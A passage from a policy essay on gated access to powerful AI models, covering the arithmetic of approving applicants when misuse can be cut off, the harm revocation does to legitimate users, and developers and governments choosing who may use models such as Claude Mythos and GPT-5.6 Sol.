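A mistaken approval does less harm when the developer can still close the user's account. Suppose a developer approves an applicant if the expected benefit, B, is greater than the expected harm. If the applicant downloads the weights, the expected harm is p × H, where p is the chance that the applicant misuses the model and H is the damage they would then do. The developer should accept anyone whose p is below B/H. If the developer can instead detect misuse and cut the user off after a fraction f of the damage, the expected harm falls to p × f × H, and the limit on p rises to B/(f × H). If f is one-tenth, the developer can accept applicants who are up to ten times as likely to misuse the model.

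The value of f depends on the kind of misuse. A spammer does harm gradually, so closing the account early prevents most of it. A person who wants instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous might need only a few good answers, and closing the account would not take those back. That may be why OpenAI asks more of biologists than of individuals who want help with ordinary security work.

In *Request Daybreak Access*, the form for what seems to be the successor to its cyber programme, OpenAI writes that identity and use-case checks will not prevent all misuse and that it combines them with other safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) also combines several measures. It proposes that the most capable systems be available only through hosted interfaces or formal agreements, with identity checks, logs and the power to revoke access, so that every use can be traced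 to an accountable party.

Revocation can harm legitimate users, who can lose their access at any time. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (August 2026), a user who had been approved for more than a month described losing access. They wrote that OpenAI had confirmed the fault was its own and asked them to verify their identity again, after which the system found them ineligible. Support staff said they could not restore the earlier result. Another user reported the same problem. According to an OpenAI help page, the verification "does not support retries or appeals".

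Losing hosted access after approval is worse than being refused without a reason, as some Llama 2 applicants were by Meta, because approved users may have built their work around the model. A researcher halfway through an experiment could lose the means to finish it. Hosted access therefore requires clear criteria for approval, and approved users also need to know what can end their access and who will correct a mistake.

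### Who should decide

Anthropic also vets applicants for its strongest models. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company offers that model to approved cyber defenders and life scientists, who apply through separate programmes.

Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, objected to the company's limits on Claude Fable 5, a more widely available model. In posts quoted by Fortune (2026), he complained that the model would be less helpful to people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease, and argued that concentrating such capabilities slows science. Black and colleagues had made much the same point about access to weights. Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South’s AI Governance Dilemma* (2026) adds that countries that cannot examine such a model before it spreads can only react once it is in products and markets.

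Governments have also begun to choose users. In June 2026, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to about 20 customers whom the Trump administration had approved, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). OpenAI did not name the customers and said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The White House's list of trusted partners seems to have been at least as confusing as Meta's queue, judging by The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*.

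Liang and colleagues wanted people outside the company to take part in access decisions through a board that published its reasoning by default. A government can overrule a developer, which their board could not do, but applicants are no better informed without published criteria.

A government can also cut off users whom the developer has already accepted. Earlier that June, days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic had taken both models offline for everyone to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, said almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for the action. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and that the company would begin restoring access the next day (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). Fable 5 users had been without the model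 for more than two weeks. Such an order could not have removed OPT-175B from a researcher's own server.
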